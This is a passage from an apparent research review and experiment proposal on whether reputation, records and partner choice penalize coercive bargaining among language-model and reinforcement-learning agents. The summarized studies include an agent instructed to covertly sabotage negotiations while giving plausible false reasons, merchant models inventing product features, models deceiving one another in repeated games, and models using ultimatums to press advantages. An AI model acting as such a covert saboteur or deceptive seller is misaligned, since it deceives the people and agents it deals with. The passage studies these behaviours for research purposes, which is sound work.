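Threats in these experiments are either only words or acts that an agent can later decide against. By contrast, *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) lets models bind themselves in CT-Bench, a board game for two copies of the same model. Each player must cross a grid of sixteen squares, using up a chip of the matching color for each square it enters. Both players have two green chips. The rest of one player's chips are red, and the rest of the other's are blue. Reaching the goal earns 20 points, and every unused chip earns 5.

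On 40 of the 80 boards, only the red player can reach the goal without help. Without a deal, the red player earns 70 if it takes a shortest route, and the blue player earns nothing. These outside options give the red player a much stronger position. Before anyone moves, the two can negotiate a contract that the game enforces. A tile contract requires a player to pay for certain squares on the other's route. A points contract requires a player who reaches the goal to hand over up to 20 points.

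The form of the contract strongly affected how the unequal players divided the gains. Tile contracts raised the weaker player's average score by 68 percent and did not significantly change the stronger player's. In 49 percent of these contracts on unequal boards, both players agreed to pay for the same number of squares. Points contracts were much more lopsided. On unequal boards, 39 percent of them awarded points to only one player, and 74 percent did so for the two Qwen models. Wyse and colleagues suggest that models fall back on an even exchange in tile contracts because a favourable one is harder to work out, as the player has to plan a new route along with the terms.

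Ultimatums worked for the stronger player. When the red player presented a points contract as take it or leave it on an unequal board, it secured an average of 7.4 points more than it promised to give. The models chose their own tactics, so those that issued ultimatums may have had other advantages. The red player always spoke first, and it took about 60 percent of the points even when neither side was stronger.

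The stronger player also gained more when the players could see each other's position, chips and best route. Wyse and colleagues ran the unequal boards with GPT-4.1 on both sides, either showing or hiding this information. The stronger player's net gain from points contracts was 12.9 with the information and 5.1 without it. A public record of which agents have few alternatives could help a coercive bargainer in the same way, by showing it whom to press.

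CT-Bench does not allow the harshest bargains, however. If the weaker player needs just one chip and gets it for nothing, it can finish with 75 points and the stronger player with 65. If it promises the maximum of 20 points in return, the stronger player finishes with 85 and the weaker one with 55. The stronger player then gains 15 points over playing alone and the weaker one 55, so even the most one-sided points contract gives the stronger player only about a fifth of the joint gain.

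The contracts also differ from coercive commitments because both players have to sign, so neither could bind itself to "8 or nothing" before talks began. Each pair negotiated once per game with no record of earlier games, so an ultimatum could not hurt the stronger player later. CT-Bench does show that some models use a binding agreement to press an advantage when the agreement's terms are easy to calculate.

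### Markets where buyers see ratings

Online marketplaces combine a public record with partner choice, and researchers have begun to simulate them with language models. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) describes a market where buyers choose sellers partly by their ratings. Sellers can advertise high quality and deliver low quality, and buyers discover the difference only after paying. The market fixes prices, so sellers cannot insist on higher ones.

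In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026), models act as merchants who revise a product listing over several rounds. Sales depend on how attractive the listing is and on a rating from zero to five stars. A merchant can invent attractive features, but the designers lower its reputation for doing so. They don't tell the merchant this, so it has to work it out from its results.

Both markets test whether ratings restrain cheating. A false listing is like a defection because the seller takes the money and delivers less than it promised. A seller who openly asks for four fifths of the gains and delivers what it described would keep its rating. Buyers could still avoid it because of its price if prices could vary and other sellers had stock.

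*Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) comes closer to the market in Atakan and Ekmekci's theory. It reports a tournament among rule-based programs, trained negotiators and language models in a market that matches buyers with sellers and varies how scarce partners are. It notes that the earlier benchmarks it reviews for language-model negotiators lacked such a market. A test of avoidance needs matching, scarcity and a record of how each agent has bargained.

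### Five parties and twenty negotiations

Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, ran the closest existing test of how a record affects hard bargainers. In their game, TASMAN, five parties (a company, public bodies and interest groups) negotiate the terms of a project. The terms cover five issues with four options each, so there are 1,024 possible packages. The parties take turns proposing a complete package, and a deal needs four of the five votes, including the proposer's. If no package passes within 15 rounds, each party gets its fallback. The same five parties negotiate twenty projects in a row.

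One party is a covert saboteur that wants every negotiation to fail but has to give plausible reasons for its votes. The other four are honest. In one setting, two of them are hard bargainers and two are more agreeable, and in the other, only one is a hard bargainer. A hard bargainer holds out for more than its minimum and concedes only when it judges that the others are unlikely to offer more, which is softer than making an inflexible demand. Every game had between 7 and 10 packages that all four honest parties could accept and could have passed without the saboteur.

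After each game, every agent gave each of the others a trust score between 0 and 1, starting from 0.5. These scores were the agents' only memory of earlier games. Sarker and colleagues compared three ways of producing them. In the first, a model counted good and bad conduct, and a formula turned the counts into a score. In the second, the model applied a rubric of five measures, such as how often a party's vote had caused a proposal to fail. In the third, the model chose its own criteria.

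The researchers tried six models and concentrated on two, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, both with reasoning turned on. The other four either reached agreement almost every time or often accepted deals worse than their fallback. The table shows how often an honest agent scored the saboteur lowest among the agent's four counterparts in the setting with two hard bargainers, compared with the 25 percent expected from guessing.

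| Scoring method | Gemini | Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Counts and a formula | 89.5–95.4% | 89.5–95.4% |
| Rubric | 74.0–76.9% | 95.5–97.4% |
| Model's own criteria | 97.8–98.1% | 75.1–89.2% |

The agents quickly learned whom to distrust. By the fifth game, every method identified the saboteur in at least 82.5 percent of assessments. The next table shows how often the agents then reached agreement. Ranges cover the three scoring methods.

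| What agents had | Gemini, two hard bargainers | Gemini, one | Grok, two hard bargainers | Grok, one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scores | 47.0% | 36.5% | 41.5% | 45.5% |
| Scores only | 47.0–53.0% | 43.0–48.5% | 41.0–46.5% | 35.5–45.0% |
| Scores and guidance | 45.0–50.5% | 42.5–52.5% | 50.5–53.5% | 58.0–68.5% |
| Guidance, every score fixed at 0.5 | 41.5% | 31.0% | 36.5% | 49.0% |
| Guidance, random scores | 46.5% | 33.5% | 46.5% | 55.5% |

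Accurate scores alone did not significantly raise the agreement rate for either model. With 200 games in each cell, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, and Gemini's rate did rise by up to 12 points in the setting with one hard bargainer. In the same setting, Grok agents with scores but no guidance did slightly worse than those without scores. Like the sellers in the car negotiation, they made little use of helpful information. *CoopEval* found a similarly weak response to records in cooperation games.

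Grok's agreement rate rose in every condition that included guidance on how to use trust in proposals and votes, by up to 23 points, from 45.5 to 68.5 percent. The two controls test whether the instructions alone could explain the gains. When every score stayed at 0.5, agreement usually fell below the rate without scores. When the scores were random, Grok's rate with one hard bargainer rose by 10 points, but the interval around that change included zero. With one hard bargainer, real scores based on the model's own criteria raised agreement 13 points more than random scores did, which is a more cautious estimate of what accurate trust contributed.

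A replay showed that unguided Grok agents had formed trust scores good enough to raise agreement. When Sarker and colleagues gave those scores to guided Grok agents, agreement with one hard bargainer present was 16.5 to 30.5 points higher than among the unguided agents. Gemini identified the saboteur very reliably when it chose its own criteria, but it gained much less from guidance than Grok did. When a Gemini hard bargainer cast the deciding refusal, it ignored or set aside its trust scores in 74 to 94 percent of cases, compared with 10 to 16 percent for Grok.

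Games usually failed because of a hard bargainer. A package can pass with one refusal but not two. Among Gemini agents with scores, about 90 percent of the failed games with two hard bargainers included a package that all the honest parties could have accepted but that the saboteur and one hard bargainer rejected. The hard bargainer had usually identified the saboteur, but it recognized that the saboteur's refusal made its own vote decisive in only 0.8 percent of these cases.

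Guidance made Grok's hard bargainers somewhat less stubborn. Their rejection rate for packages that beat their own fallback was 3.1 to 8.9 percentage points lower than that of hard bargainers without scores. In their reasoning, they more often argued that a trusted party had probably offered all it could, or that the saboteur would go on blocking. Here a partner's good record made hard bargainers more willing to settle, which could not have happened if they had truly bound themselves.

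### When firmness looks like sabotage

The trust scores sometimes failed to distinguish a saboteur from an honest party that bargained hard. Sarker and colleagues looked at votes on offers that beat the voter's fallback, and separated proposers with low trust scores (below 0.45) from those with high ones (above 0.55). In most conditions, 69 to 100 percent of the votes on low-trust proposers were on the saboteur's proposals. When Gemini used the rubric, only 27 to 30 percent were, and most of the rest were on proposals from honest hard bargainers.

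The rubric's measures help to explain this. One measure, for blame, is the share of rounds in which a party refused, counting only rounds where exactly enough parties refused to block the proposal. If there are five such rounds, and the saboteur refuses in all five and a hard bargainer in four, the saboteur scores 1.0 and the hard bargainer 0.8, while an agreeable party that always accepted scores 0. Another measure counts refusals that most of the group did not share, and it also treats the two alike whenever they refuse together. Only one of the five measures, which checks votes against a party's stated reasons and priorities, takes into account why a party refused.

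This need not happen with every model. Grok used the same rubric and gave low scores mostly to the saboteur. Gemini's rubric scores were also close together. The saboteur scored only 0.15 below the average honest party, so a small error could push an honest party below the cutoff.

A low score of this kind could be the penalty on coercive bargainers that the hopeful view predicts. In every condition, agents accepted proposals from low-trust parties 9.0 to 39.9 percentage points less often than proposals from high-trust parties. Some of that gap may come from the proposals themselves, because a hard bargainer's package can be better than a voter's fallback but worse than other packages. But the rubric would also lower the score of an agent with a defensive commitment, because an agent that refuses every offer below 5 blocks proposals just as an agent that demands 8 does. If others avoided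 both, the record would discourage the refusals that make coercion unprofitable.

When models chose their own criteria, they gave 73 to 77 percent of the weight to consistency with a party's stated priorities and willingness to compromise. A committed demander would score very high on consistency and very low on compromise. Grok gave consistency 53.0 percent of the weight and compromise 21.5 percent, so it might well trust an agent that had always said "8 or nothing" and always meant it. Gemini weighted them almost equally, at 38.2 and 34.7 percent. How much a reputation hurts a coercive bargainer could therefore depend on which model judges it.

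TASMAN can't show how large the loss would be, because its parties cannot choose or leave one another. All five meet in all twenty games, and a distrusted party faces only more refusals and a smaller say in what others propose. The main results also average the gains of the honest parties, so they don't show whether hard bargainers earned more or less than agreeable ones. Proposers come closest to avoiding a party when they design a deal to pass without its vote. Of the proposals that Sarker and colleagues classified, 41 to 52 percent were designed to pass without the saboteur when proposers had guidance, compared with at most 13 percent when they had no scores. But a deal can pass without only one party's vote, so if the saboteur refuses everything, all four honest parties must agree. The others then still need a hard bargainer's consent, however little they trust it.

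## An experiment to test whether partner choice penalizes coercion

A test of whether reputation restrains coercive bargainers needs a single population that combines partner choice, a record of past conduct, and agents that have bound themselves to coercive demands. TASMAN lacks partner choice.

Researchers have so far studied these ingredients one or two at a time. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, let 32 reinforcement learners choose partners for the prisoner's dilemma after seeing each other's last one, five or ten moves. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), language models were told whether a partner had a cooperative or a competitive reputation, then played 20 rounds with it. The partner followed either an extortionate or a generous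 script. In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), learners negotiated who joined a team and how its members divided a reward, and anyone left out got nothing. The table compares these three studies with the main ones from earlier sections.

| Study | Game | Record | Partner choice | Coercive commitment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anastassacos and colleagues (2019) | Prisoner's dilemma | Last move | Yes, and the chosen agent must play | None |
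| Son and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | Last one, five or ten moves | Yes, and the chosen agent must play | None |
| *CoopEval* | Four cooperation games | Last three rounds, or more | None | None |
| Ren and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma and two others | Opinions and gossip | Agents keep or cut links | None |
| de Melo and colleagues | Prisoner's dilemma | A label | None | Scripted extortion, never announced |
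| Zheng and colleagues | Ultimatum game | Last round with the same partner | None | None |
| de Jong and colleagues | Ultimatum game | News of past offers | Responders cut links | None, but some agents never move from 4.5 |
| *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* | Team bargaining | None | Yes | None |
| Sarker and colleagues | Five-party negotiation | Trust scores | None | Hard bargainers, free to concede |
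| Oesterheld and colleagues | Threat scenarios | None | None | Threats described in text |

A dozen searches of the preprint literature up to December 2026 found no study with all three. The ultimatum-game experiment by de Jong and colleagues comes closest, because its responders could leave stingy proposers and pass on news about them. But its fixed agents asked for less than half of the pie, so their commitment was defensive.

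### Twenty agents and a pie of 10

Each population in the proposed experiment has 20 agents, as in the societies that Anastassacos and colleagues plotted, but half are buyers and half are sellers. A buyer and a seller who reach a deal share a pie of 10. An agent can make one deal per round and earns nothing in a round without one. The agents are divided into two sides so that fair partners can run out. In a single pool, agents that avoided coercers could always deal with each other.

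Before anyone has a partner, the software binds three agents on each side for the whole run:

- The greedy agent accepts no deal that gives it less than 8.
- The defensive agent refuses any deal that gives it less than 5, and never asks for more than 5.
- The threatening agent also demands 8. If the other side refuses, it destroys 3 units of the refuser's payoff at a cost of 1 to itself.

The other agents stay flexible. Two flexible agents split the pie evenly without haggling, and so do a flexible agent and a defensive one. A flexible agent that meets a demand for 8 can take the remaining 2 or refuse. The game excludes persuasion so that any penalty on a coercer has to come from whether other agents choose, leave or refuse it.

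Each agent sees its counterpart's commitment when they meet, before making any decision. Nobody sees it earlier, because if everyone could read commitments in advance, the record would add no information. Agents commit first and then act, as in a standard model of commitment used in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025). Some commitment schemes require agents to show each other their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. Here the software blocks any deal that would break a commitment, so agents don't need to trust each other's word. This enforcement matters most for language models. An instruction to stand firm doesn't bind them, since the hard bargainers in TASMAN conceded, and the models in *When Agents Lie* (2026) deceived one another in repeated games.

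The commitment fixes only the terms an agent accepts. Greedy and threatening agents still learn whom to approach, so they can seek out agents that tend to give in. Each reinforcement learner has one network for choosing partners and another for answering demands, a design taken from the 2019 experiment. Experimenters can freeze or replace either network to see which is responsible for a result.

The next table shows the payoff that the agent named on the left gets from one meeting if every flexible agent gives in to demands for 8. The last column shows the agent's average payoff under random pairing, where seven of the ten possible counterparts are flexible.

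| | Meets flexible | Meets greedy | Meets defensive | Meets threatening | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 5 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 4.4 |
| Greedy | 8 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 5.3 |
| Defensive | 5 | 0 | 5 | −3 | 3.7 |
| Threatening | 8 | −1 | −1 | −4 | 5.0 |

Without partner choice or refusals, the coercive agents therefore earn more than a flexible agent. The penalty is −0.9 for the greedy agent and −0.6 for the threatening agent. The defensive agent earns 0.7 less than a flexible one, although no agent avoids it. If reputation works as hoped, partner choice should make the coercers' penalties positive without adding to the defensive agent's losses.

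### Four ways to meet

The experiment compares four pairing rules. Random pairing matches buyers and sellers by chance, as in the control condition of the 2019 experiment. Under one-sided choice, buyers take turns in random order to pick a free seller, who has to bargain with them. A greedy seller can then lose partners, but a greedy buyer cannot.

Under mutual consent, each buyer asks one seller, each seller accepts at most one of the buyers who asked, and buyers still without a partner ask again. Mutual choice and proposals from one side each have precedents. In *Enhancing Cooperation through Selective Interaction and Long-term Experiences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reinforcement learners played only when both had chosen each other. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) compared a market that pairs language models at random with one where the proposing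 side picks whom to talk to and several proposers may approach the same agent.

Under the exit rule, the software pairs agents at random, but either agent can leave after seeing the other's demand. The software re-pairs agents that leave one time. An agent that leaves a greedy partner for a fair one gets 5 instead of 2. Leaving a threatening partner counts as a refusal, so the agent loses 3 and ends up with 2 even if its next partner is fair, the same as if it had given in. The exit rule may therefore restrain inflexible demands but do nothing about threats, which agents can escape only by never meeting the threatener.

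### What agents know about each other

The record also takes four forms. In the first condition, agents see no record. In the second, they see whether each candidate's last meeting ended in a deal. In the third, they see the full record, which lists each candidate's last five meetings, what each side demanded and whether they reached a deal. In the fourth, the software shuffles the full records among the agents on each side every round, so the record shown for each candidate belongs to another agent.

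A record of only the last outcome may do more harm than good. Under random pairing, if flexible agents always give in, the greedy agent completes seven deals in ten, the defensive agent eight, and the flexible agents all ten. Agents that avoid anyone whose last talks failed would therefore avoid the greedy and defensive agents almost equally often, and would never avoid the flexible agents, whose concessions make coercion profitable. The full record includes both sides' demands, so agents could use it to tell a refusal of 2 from a refusal of 5.

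Showing identities also lets coercers see who has given in before. Son and colleagues found something similar in the prisoner's dilemma when they told agents who their opponent was. With a record of only one past move, the share of games ending in mutual cooperation fell below 30 percent. With five or ten moves, it was above 50 percent and no longer significantly different from runs without identities. They attribute this to defectors using the identities to find agents that always cooperated and avoid those that retaliated. The main experiment should therefore hide identities and show five meetings, and a follow-up can add identities.

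A record of facts alone also seems preferable to a judgment. In *PieArena*, Zhu and colleagues had a language model rate each negotiator from 0 to 100 on integrity, reliability, reciprocity, collaboration and conduct, and averaged the five ratings. Such a score might well lower a coercer's standing, but the penalty would depend partly on the judge's taste.

The shuffled records, like TASMAN's random trust scores, control for the possibility that agents react to having a record, whatever it contains. De Melo and colleagues assigned reputations independently of how the scripted partner went on to play, but the older language models in their study still cooperated 58.5 percent of the time with partners labelled cooperative and 33.4 percent with partners labelled competitive. On a scale from 0 to 1, the label's effect size was almost as large as that of the partner's actual play for GPT-4o (0.66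 against 0.72) and far smaller for Claude 3.5 (0.17 against 0.96). If shuffled records produce the same penalty as true ones, coercers are not losing partners because of their conduct.

### Spare partners

The experiment varies the supply of partners by changing the numbers of buyers and sellers. The populations have 10 buyers and 10 sellers, 9 and 11, or 8 and 12, so zero, two or four sellers go without a partner even if every buyer finds one. Each side always includes one agent of each committed kind.

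Suppose there are 8 buyers and 12 sellers, everybody reads full records, and deals need mutual consent. Six buyers and ten sellers are flexible or defensive, and the six buyers deal with six of those sellers. The greedy and threatening sellers find no partner and earn nothing. The four remaining flexible or defensive sellers can deal only with the greedy buyer or the threatening one. A flexible seller in that position does better to accept 2 than to go without a deal, so the coercive buyers earn 8 each while flexible buyers earn 5.

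Partner choice would then punish a coercive seller and reward a coercive buyer in the same market. A surplus of two sellers is enough to produce this result, which resembles the one that Atakan and Ekmekci derived for firms and workers in unequal numbers. With ten buyers and ten sellers, the fair agents all pair with each other and coercers on both sides earn nothing. The experiment should therefore report penalties for buyers and sellers separately, and compare each committed agent only with flexible agents on its own side.

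### Splitting the payoff into three parts

An agent's average payoff per round is the proportion of rounds in which it gets a partner (its match rate), times the proportion of those meetings that end in a deal (its agreement rate), times the average amount it receives per deal (its share). Other agents can lower a coercer's match rate by avoiding it and its agreement rate by refusing its terms. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

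| Agent | Match rate | Agreement rate | Share | Payoff per round | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible | 0.90 | 0.95 | 5 | 4.28 | |
| Greedy, often avoided | 0.60 | 0.80 | 8 | 3.84 | 0.44 |
| Greedy, less often avoided | 0.70 | 0.80 | 8 | 4.48 | −0.20 |

Both greedy agents lose many partners and have a fifth of their remaining deals refused, but only one of them would have done better by being flexible. At an agreement rate of 0.80, a greedy agent breaks even with the flexible agent at a match rate of about 0.67, where it completes 62.5 percent as many deals. A researcher who saw only that agents avoid the greedy agent could not tell whether it was doing better or worse than the flexible one.

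The three parts also show how much of a penalty comes from refusals and how much from avoidance. With the flexible agent's match and agreement rates, a greedy agent would earn 0.90 × 0.95 × 8 = 6.84. Refusals lower this to 5.76, and avoidance lowers it further, to 3.84 in one case and 4.48 in the other. Avoidance reduces the greedy agent's earnings more than refusals do in both cases. If most of a penalty came from refusals, it would depend on agents continuing to turn down 2 and get nothing, a habit that reinforcement learning tends to remove.

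A threatener loses 1 whenever it carries out a threat. With a match rate of 0.70 and an agreement rate of 0.80, it carries out a threat in 14 percent of rounds and earns 4.48 − 0.14 = 4.34, still slightly more than the flexible agent. Agents' payoffs should also include, as a separate item, the harm they suffer from others' threats. Counting only completed deals would hide all of this, much as cooperation rates hide extortion.

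### Letting agents choose their commitments

Fixed commitments measure what a coercer loses when two agents on each side are coercive. That penalty changes as coercers become rarer or more common, so it does not settle whether learners would give up coercion. In the next stage, each agent therefore picks one of the four policies every 100 rounds, and the software binds it to that policy until the next choice. An agent learns from its total payoff over the 100 rounds. If it learned from single rounds, it would be rewarded immediately for demanding 8 and might never connect the demand with partners it lost later.

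Random pairing again provides a benchmark. If agents choose only between flexible and greedy, and flexible agents always give in, the greedy share should settle at 60 percent, as in the commitment race over the same pie. Partner choice restrains coercion if the greedy share settles well below 60 percent. On the hopeful view, it should fall to almost zero.

The starting mixture of agents could decide the result. Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026), in *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, analysed learners that keep a partner only if both have just cooperated. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by c and raises its partner's by b. They show that in two-round episodes, cooperation spreads only if b times the variance of the agents' cooperation rates is greater than 2c. With b = 20 and c = 1, the variance must exceed 0.1. If half the agents always cooperate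 and half always defect, the variance is 0.25 and cooperation spreads. If every agent cooperates half the time, the average cooperation rate is the same, but the variance is zero and defection spreads.

Bargaining has the same weakness, since leaving a partner helps only while enough of the others are fair. The second stage should therefore start different populations with a tenth, half and nine tenths of the agents coercive. If all the populations end up with about the same share of coercive agents, the result depends on the rules and the record. If they don't, partner choice may keep coercion rare but be unable to remove it once it is common.

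Language models need a different procedure, because experimenters usually can't retrain them during play. One option is to let agents write their own strategies and have the next generation inherit from those that earned most. Vallinder and Hughes (2024) did this with a donation game, keeping the better-earning half of the agents each generation. Cooperation rose over ten generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) points out that this design cannot rule out that the models drift in some direction whenever they rewrite a strategy, so it adds a neutral condition without selection. The same check here would draw the surviving agents at random. If coercive commitments became just as common that way, profit would not explain their spread.

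*CoopEval* simulated users who switch to whichever model earns more, starting from the payoffs of every possible pairing. With repeated play, average payoffs rose from 0.59 to 0.99 of the way from full defection to full cooperation. The analysis excluded reputation because the developers could not construct the table of payoffs it requires. Under reputation, an agent's payoff depends on how its partners have fared with everyone else, so experimenters have to rerun the whole population for each mixture of policies.

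### The same setup with defectors

The most important control replaces bargaining with a prisoner's dilemma and keeps everything else the same, including the two sides, the rules for meeting and the forms of the record. The software makes one agent on each side always defect. Agents get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 8 and its partner gets 0. An agent facing a defector therefore does better by defecting too, whereas an agent facing a coercive bargainer does better by giving in.

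| | Facing a defector | Facing a demand for 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff from going along | 0 | 2 |
| Payoff from resisting | 2 | 0 |
| What the other side gets if the agent goes along | 8 | 8 |
| What the other side gets if the agent resists | 2 | 0 |

If defectors in this setup earn less than cooperators while greedy agents earn more than flexible ones, then reputation restrains cheating but not coercion, at least under these rules. Without the comparison between defectors and cooperators, a failure to penalize coercers would be hard to interpret, because the agents might not have trained long enough or might have ignored the record. In either case, they would have failed to punish defectors too.

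### Scripted and learned counterparts

In some runs, scripts replace the flexible learners. One script always gives in, another always refuses, and a third gives in only if it cannot find a fair partner. The first two set the upper and lower limits on what a coercer can earn from any mixture of giving in and refusing, and the third comes close to what a sensible target would do. Comparing learned agents with these scripts shows whether the agents have learned to protect themselves. *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for price negotiation, also uses counterparts that follow fixed policies. One family plays hardball, to test whether a model can recognise the tactic without conceding too much or holding out until the talks fail.

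Training changes how much a tough opponent can extract. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters bargained as a buyer against sellers with different instructions. Training raised its share of the available surplus from 15 to 70 percent against a seller that begged, from 5 to 50 percent against one that insulted and threatened it, and from nothing to 13 percent against one that refused nearly every offer. The penalty on coercion could also depend on what the targets have practised, so experimenters should train some populations with coercers present from the start and introduce coercers to others only after training.

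### Wording for language models

Language models are trained on text about ultimatums, threats and the prisoner's dilemma, and they may repeat what they learned from it. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) shows models the payoffs without naming the game, labels the actions A and B, and sets each game in six contexts, including business, teamwork and international relations. The proposed experiment can do the same. A prompt would state that the other party can accept only deals that give it at least 8, and would avoid words like "greedy", "threat" and "fair". Agents also should not get characters like those in RepuNet, where Ren and colleagues gave each agent a name, an age and a nationality.

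The commitment also needs plain wording. In one *GT-HarmBench* (2026) template, the other party has signed a binding legal agreement with significant penalties. Other versions add that keeping the promise is a matter of integrity, or mention a strong record of honouring commitments. Those additions would introduce moral pressure or reputation in the one place where the experiment needs to hold them constant.

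Models may also fail to understand what is at stake. In early tests for their study of surrogate goals, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models never gave in to threats. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats, such as a threat to spend $100 on baking pineapple pizzas unless the target suspends its campaign, as readily as to real ones. The researchers had to add instructions against this before they could test anything else. As a check, the experiment can include an agent whose threat would destroy nothing. If models give in to it as often as to a real threat, they aren't responding to the threatened harm.

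A second check is whether models accept a deal that no sensible agent would turn down. De Melo and colleagues tested models on the harmony game, where cooperating is better whatever the other player does. Their newer reasoning models cooperated almost every time, but the older models without a reasoning step did not. The equivalent here is a committed agent that demands only 4, leaving the model 6. A model that refuses has probably misread the game or rejects any commitment on principle. In either case, its refusals of 2 are little evidence about reputation.

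Models may also neglect the partners they could switch to. In a test from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a trained seller spoke to an average of 2.39 buyers before closing a deal, but GPT-5.1 without reasoning spoke to only 1.11. An agent that rarely looks beyond its first partner will accept a harsh demand even when fair partners are available. Similarly, *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) reports that repeated dealings did little to restrain experts who cheated their customers, because the language models playing the customers didn't enforce honesty. The experiment should record how many candidates each agent considered, so that researchers can tell whether an agent that stayed with a coercive partner had no alternative or didn't look for one.

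### How many runs

Agents in one population learn from each other's behaviour, so a single early accident can change what all of them learn. The 14 flexible agents in a run are therefore not 14 independent observations. Each run should supply one number per side and policy, the flexible agents' average payoff minus the committed agent's. Sarker and colleagues likewise calculated their results for each series of twenty negotiations and based their intervals on the variation between series.

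Suppose the penalty varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the experiment should detect a difference of 0.5 between two conditions, such as random pairing and mutual consent. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number of runs per condition is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.8² / 0.5² ≈ 40.1,

which rounds up to 41. Four rules for meeting, four forms of record and three levels of supply make 48 conditions, so the whole design needs 1,968 runs, and the prisoner's dilemma control doubles that. Previous experiments were smaller. Anastassacos and colleagues averaged 14 runs and Son and colleagues 20. With the same spread, 14 runs per condition would reliably detect only differences of about 0.85, and 20 only differences of about 0.71.

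A sensible first stage would use six conditions, all with ten buyers and ten sellers. Random pairing and mutual consent would each run with no record and with the full record, and mutual consent would also run with the last outcome and with shuffled records. This stage needs 246 runs, or 492 with the prisoner's dilemma control, which is a quarter of the full 1,968. It tests partner choice where it has the best chance of working, because fair agents on both sides can pair off exactly. If coercers do well even then, the other rules and the unequal populations matter less.

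The first stage would also measure the figure we guessed to be 0.8. If it is actually 1.2, each condition needs 91 runs. Matching runs across conditions can reduce the number. Sarker and colleagues did this by using the same random seeds and order of proposers in each condition and comparing each series with its counterpart. If the figure is 0.8 and matched runs have a correlation of 0.5, 21 pairs would be enough. But populations of learners may drift apart so quickly that the correlation is close to zero, so the plan shouldn't count on this reduction.

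The design needs to be even smaller for language models, because 41 runs of 20 agents, at 200 rounds per run, would require at least 164,000 decisions for one condition, about three times as many as in all of *CoopEval*.

### Possible results

With 41 runs and a standard deviation of 0.8, the 95 percent interval around a penalty extends about 0.25 in each direction. The interval for the example's penalty of 0.44 would exclude zero, but the interval for the advantage of 0.20 would include it. In the table, a penalty means that the whole interval lies above zero. Before the first run, researchers should decide how they will interpret the results and specify the most important comparison, which is between mutual consent with the full record and random pairing with no record.

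| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Defectors, greedy agents and threatening agents all face a penalty, and defensive agents no more than under random pairing | Under these rules, reputation restrains coercion as it restrains defection |
| Defectors face a penalty, but greedy and threatening agents do not | Evidence from the prisoner's dilemma does not carry over to bargaining |
| Greedy agents face a penalty, but threatening agents do not | Being able to go elsewhere limits demands, but not threats that reach those who refuse |
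| Greedy, threatening and defensive agents all face a larger penalty than under random pairing | Agents avoid inflexible partners of every kind, and reputation discourages resistance along with coercion |
| Only defensive agents face a penalty | The record helps coercers, because agents that refuse them lose partners and agents that give in do not |
| Coercive sellers face a penalty in unequal populations, but coercive buyers profit | Scarcity decides who can coerce, and reputation protects only those with spare partners |
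| The penalty is as large with shuffled records as with true ones | Agents react to having a record or a choice, and not to what a partner has done |
| Coercers face a penalty from scripted targets that look for fair partners, but not from learned ones | Leaving would work, but training has not taught agents to do it |
| Coercers face a penalty at first, but coercion spreads once agents choose their commitments | The penalty is real but too weak, or disappears as coercers become common or targets learn to give in |
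| Nobody faces a penalty, including defectors | The setup does not restrain anyone, and the experiment says nothing about coercion in particular |
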